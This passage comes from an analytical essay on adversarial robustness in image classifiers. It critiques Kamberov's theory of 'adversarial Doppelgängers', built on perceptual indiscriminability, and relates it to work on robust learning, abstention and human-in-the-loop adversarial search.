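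The theorem also relies on a strong assumption, which the paper calls continuity almost everywhere. It requires the classifier to give the same label, with probability 1, to inputs less than δ₁ apart. A classifier that cuts the number line at 5 is continuous everywhere except at that point, but it violates the assumption if inputs occur on both sides of 5, because some pairs closer than δ₁ get different labels. Given the assumption, one direction of the proof is immediate, since pairs close for the oracle are close for the classifier and so share a label. The other direction fails for a classifier that gives every input the same label, because it is robust whatever features it extracts, as Wang and colleagues note.

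Their practical conclusion is more convincing. If a classifier of handwritten digits uses background pixels that people ignore, an attacker can change those pixels without changing anything the oracle uses. Leaving out a feature that people use makes a classifier less accurate but does not create this weakness. However, their oracle is free of noise, so the model does not cover pairs that people can tell apart only on some trials.

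Kamberov compares networks with people more directly. Following earlier work on model metamers, he calls two inputs indiscriminable to a network if they produce the same activations in some layer. They then produce the same activations in every later layer, so the relation is transitive, unlike indiscriminability for people. But this definition requires activations to be exactly equal, whereas people can't discriminate inputs whose differences fall below a threshold. If a network's activations only had to agree within a threshold, small differences could accumulate, and its relation could be intransitive too.

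### Chains of indiscriminable inputs

Kamberov asks when a classifier can be regular, meaning that it has no adversarial Doppelgängers. His main argument uses chains in which each input is indiscriminable from the next. If the first and last inputs have different labels, the label must change somewhere along the chain, and the two neighbouring inputs where it first changes are adversarial Doppelgängers.

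If chains of indiscriminable steps connect all inputs, every classifier that uses at least two labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. For example, when w = 1.1, eight indiscriminable steps lead from one end of the range 100 to 200 to the other. Training therefore cannot produce a regular classifier with two labels for this range.

If chains do not connect all inputs, the inputs fall into separate groups. A regular classifier must give every input in a group the same label, so it can use at most as many labels as there are groups. Suppose the inputs are the intensities from 100 to 120 and from 140 to 160. Chains connect the intensities within each block, but 140 is about 1.17 times 120, so no step crosses the gap. A regular classifier with two labels must therefore give one to the lower block and the other to the upper block. If swapping the two labels does not count as a different division,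 three groups can be divided between them in three ways, and four groups in seven.

This conclusion is sensitive to small changes. Adding the intensity 130 would connect the blocks, because 130 is indiscriminable from both 120 and 140. Raising the criterion from 75% to 91% correct would also connect them, because it increases w from 1.1 to 1.2.

If every possible image counts as an input, the space of digital images is almost certainly connected. Suppose people cannot notice a change of one level in a single colour value. Then at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 such changes turn any CIFAR-10 picture into any other. Any classifier that assigns more than one label must therefore have adversarial Doppelgängers somewhere along such a path, though perhaps only among pictures that look like nothing in particular.

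Separate groups are possible if only natural photographs count as inputs, but that would exclude many of the altered images that researchers worry about. The robust risk handles this better, because it requires correct labels only for natural inputs and their perturbation sets. Suppose natural inputs are spread evenly across the two blocks, with label A for the lower block and B for the upper, and an attacker may replace an input with any intensity indiscriminable from it, including one in the gap. The intensity 129 is indiscriminable from both 119 and 141, so whichever label a classifier gives it, an attacker can use it to get one of those two inputs misclassified. The best classifier changes its label at about 127.3 and leaves about 11% of natural inputs open to attack.

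If the upper block started at 146 instead, a classifier could have zero robust risk. Attackers could raise inputs from the lower block only to just under 132 and lower inputs from the upper block only to just over 132.7, so a cut at 132.3 would separate the two blocks. This classifier is not regular on the whole range, because 132 and 133 are indiscriminable but have different labels. But neither is a natural input, and an attacker could not turn the same natural input into both. Kamberov's impossibility result therefore does not rule out robustness in the sense of Montasser and colleagues.

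The chain argument also guarantees only one bad pair, but the share of inputs open to attack can vary widely. With a single cut at 150 and inputs spread evenly from 100 to 200, an attacker can change the label of every input between 136.4 and 165, about 29% of them. If a classifier switched labels at every whole number, every input would be open to attack. Kamberov distinguishes the worst case from chance by measuring how mixed the labels are in each phenomenal neighbourhood. At 140, about 15% of the neighbourhood lies at or above the cut, so a random indiscriminable replacement would change the label about 15% of the time, while an attacker could change it every time.

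### Accuracy and Doppelgängers

Kamberov argues that accuracy and robustness to adversarial Doppelgängers do not trade off when accuracy is very high or very low, although researchers often report that training for robustness reduces accuracy. He assumes that the true labels come from a regular classifier, so indiscriminable inputs always have the same true label. His results concern recall, the share of each class that a classifier labels correctly.

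Suppose two classes each have probability 0.5 and every phenomenal neighbourhood has probability 0.05, a tenth of a class. If a classifier mislabels an input x and gives the same wrong label to the whole neighbourhood of x, it mislabels at least a tenth of the class, and its recall for that class is at most 0.9. So once recall exceeds 0.9 for both classes, every mislabelled input has an indiscriminable counterpart that the classifier labels differently. Every error is then an adversarial Doppelgänger, and correcting errors improves both accuracy and robustness.

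The same reasoning applies when recall is very low. If a classifier labels an entire neighbourhood correctly, its recall for that class is at least 0.1. So when recall is below 0.1 for both classes, every correctly labelled input has an adversarial Doppelgänger.

A highly accurate classifier can still have many Doppelgängers. Suppose indiscriminability is transitive and a classifier mislabels 1% of the inputs in every group of indiscriminable inputs. It is 99% accurate, but every input is indiscriminable from another that the classifier labels differently, so an attacker could change the label of any input.

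The theorem depends on a lower limit on the probability of phenomenal neighbourhoods. If N neighbourhoods are disjoint, their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one has a probability of 1/N or less. A million photographs of different scenes could easily have disjoint neighbourhoods. With two classes of probability 0.5, the required recall would then be at least 1 − 2/1,000,000 = 0.999998. Since natural images probably contain far more than a million disjoint neighbourhoods, the theorem has very little relevance to classifiers anyone is likely to build.

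Kamberov later says that it is enough for every neighbourhood to have a positive probability, without a common lower limit. That is incorrect, as an example in his supplement shows if we leave out zero, whose neighbourhood has probability zero. The inputs are then the positive and negative numbers, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The true label depends only on the sign, and Weber's law with w = 1.1 holds on each side of zero. Every neighbourhood has a positive probability, but this probability can be arbitrarily small for inputs near zero.

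Suppose a classifier places the boundary at a positive number ε instead of at zero. It mislabels every input between 0 and ε, but only those above ε/1.1 have an indiscriminable counterpart with the other label.

| Boundary ε | Accuracy | Errors that are Doppelgängers, as a share of all inputs | As a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 52% | 1.0% | 2% |
| 0.74 | 65% | 2.3% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.5% | 9% |
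| 0.01 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 9% |

About nine tenths of the errors are not adversarial Doppelgängers, however close the accuracy gets to 100%. The example also illustrates the trade-off that Kamberov allows at intermediate accuracies. Moving the boundary from 1.5 to 0.74 improves accuracy but more than doubles the number of mislabelled Doppelgängers. Moving it further towards zero improves accuracy again and reduces that number.

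### Why continuity is not enough

Kamberov shows that a regular classifier's labelling is continuous in the perceptual topology, meaning that the inputs with any given label form an open set. If a classifier is regular, every input with label A has a phenomenal neighbourhood in which all inputs have label A. The inputs with label A are therefore a union of these neighbourhoods, which is open.

The converse is false. A counterexample is the scale with levels 0 to 10, where levels that differ by 2 or less are indiscriminable, with levels 0 to 5 labelled "low" and 6 to 10 labelled "high". In the perceptual topology, the smallest open set around each level contains only levels with the same label, so both labelled sets are open and the labels are continuous. But the observer cannot tell 5 from 6, which have different labels.

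The ring of eleven levels is a more extreme case because its topology is discrete, so every set is open and every classifier is continuous, even one that assigns labels at random. But chains connect all the levels, so every classifier with two labels has adversarial Doppelgängers. Continuity and robustness differ here because intersections of neighbourhoods can separate 5 from 6 through comparisons with other stimuli, while robustness depends on whether the observer can tell the two apart directly.

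The mismatch disappears if indiscriminability is transitive, because the open sets are then unions of groups of indiscriminable inputs. Continuous labels are therefore constant on each group, and the classifier is regular. In general, however, a test of robustness should use the phenomenal neighbourhoods themselves, and its result does not depend on whether the topology they generate is metrizable.

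A regular classifier also has no decision boundaries in the perceptual topology, and Kamberov concludes that these boundaries are artefacts of the metrics researchers use. But the split between 5 and 6 has no boundary in this topology either, because the sets of levels on both sides are open. So the lack of a boundary isn't evidence that a classifier treats indiscriminable inputs alike.

### Human labellers and abstention

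People would fail the same chain test. If someone calls an intensity of 100 "dim" and one of 200 "bright", and always gives the same answer to each intensity in between, they must somewhere give different answers to two intensities they cannot tell apart. Since no consistent labeller can pass the test, failing it does not show that classifiers are worse than people. Kamberov accepts that many classification problems have no regular solution because their categories are ambiguous.

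People's answers near a boundary usually vary from trial to trial, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a person never calls 100 bright and always calls 200 bright, the rate of "bright" answers must rise by 100 percentage points over the eight indiscriminable steps between them, so at least one step must account for 12.5 points or more. With a classifier that gives fixed labels, the whole 100-point rise happens in one step.

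More importantly, the chain argument implies only that a labeller must treat some indiscriminable pair differently, and that pair can be a borderline case that nobody could classify with confidence. Adversarial examples are troubling because classifiers also fail on clear cases. A person who could not distinguish Kamberov's two cat pictures would have no visual reason to call one Persian and the other tabby. The fact that some failures are unavoidable does not make failures on clear cases acceptable, so a useful measure of robustness should distinguish between the two.

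One way to do this is to let the classifier abstain. With w = 1.1, suppose it answers A below 140, abstains from 140 up to 154, and answers B from 154 upwards. Any intensity indiscriminable from one below 140 is below 1.1 × 140 = 154, so no indiscriminable pair gets both A and B. The abstention range must be at least one JND wide, because if the classifier answered B from 150 upwards, 139 and 151 would be indiscriminable but get different labels.

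Abstaining prevents an attacker from ever turning A into B, but it leaves fewer inputs with an answer that an attacker can't remove. If inputs are spread evenly from 100 to 200, the classifier abstains on 14% of them, and an attacker can push inputs between 127.3 and 140, or between 154 and 169.4, into the range where it abstains. On the remaining 58%, the classifier gives a definite answer that no indiscriminable change can remove. A classifier that simply cuts the range at 150 gives such an answer on 71% of inputs.

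Whether this counts as robust depends on how one treats abstention. The intensities 139 and 141 are indiscriminable, but the classifier labels one and abstains on the other. If abstention counts as a third label, they are adversarial Doppelgängers, and the chain argument applies as before. Kamberov similarly warns about labelling unfamiliar data "NA", since an unfamiliar input may be indiscriminable from one in the training data. The difference may be harmless if abstaining means asking a person to decide, but it may be harmful if abstaining makes a vehicle brake suddenly.

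Some research on abstention needs no perturbation set. In the approach that Montasser calls PQ learning, the learner gets labelled examples from one source and unlabelled test inputs from another, which an attacker may have chosen. The goal is to make few errors on the test inputs while rarely abstaining on inputs from the original source. The guarantee limits errors on the test inputs but not abstentions, and Montasser and colleagues point out that the classifier may abstain on most of these inputs if they are adversarial.

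### Applying the definition to images

Building a perturbation set from indiscriminable images requires data from people. Kamberov reports no experiment with human observers, and his claim that most people cannot tell the two cat pictures apart appears only in a figure caption. Once an experimenter has chosen the task, criterion and viewing conditions, a single pair of images is easy to test. If people's true accuracy is 65%, about 90 trials are enough to place it two standard errors below a threshold of 75%.

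No experiment can measure a whole phenomenal neighbourhood. Changing each colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture by at most one level can produce 3^3072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. An experimenter could test one attack on 1,000 pictures with about 90,000 trials, but the result would not cover alterations the attack did not find.

Montasser and colleagues study whether a learner needs a complete description of the perturbation sets, and they mention images that are indistinguishable to the human eye as a possible application. Their learner can query a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled input, the oracle either confirms that the classifier is correct on the input's whole perturbation set or returns an altered input that the classifier mislabels.

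Montasser and colleagues prove that a perfect attack oracle is enough exactly when some learner can limit its total number of mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the examples one by one. For classifiers that cut a scale at one point, a learner can keep to at most eight mistakes if the scale has 256 levels. No limit is possible on a continuous scale, because the opponent can always choose another intensity between those already labelled. For images, no perfect oracle exists, since people cannot inspect every alteration. A learner can use an imperfect attack instead, but robustness is then guaranteed only against that attack, and only if the attack does not adapt over time.

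People can take part in such an attack. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, used a search algorithm that proposes a set of altered images and asks a person to pick the ones closest to the original. It then uses those choices to generate the next set. The person only has to rank images, so the method needs no numerical distance. With at most 20 images in each set, the search found mislabelled images after a person had answered only about ten questions. It also succeeded against networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes.

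People always compare the images with the same original, so the search does not drift away from it through a chain of indiscriminable steps. But the closest image in a set may still look different from the original. Salamati and colleagues describe their adversarial examples as perceptually indistinguishable, which ranking alone cannot establish. To use the method with a definition based on indiscriminability, an experimenter would also have to test how well people can tell the images in each final pair apart, and count only the pairs whose discriminability falls below the chosen criterion.

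Even this would be too slow for training, since a network may need millions of altered images. Researchers would have to measure a sample of pairs and fit a model that predicts which other pairs people can tell apart. They would have to test the model on new photographs, new kinds of alteration and new observers, and especially on images an attacker has chosen to exploit its errors. The model could be a distance with a cut-off, or it could predict discrimination directly without obeying the triangle inequality.
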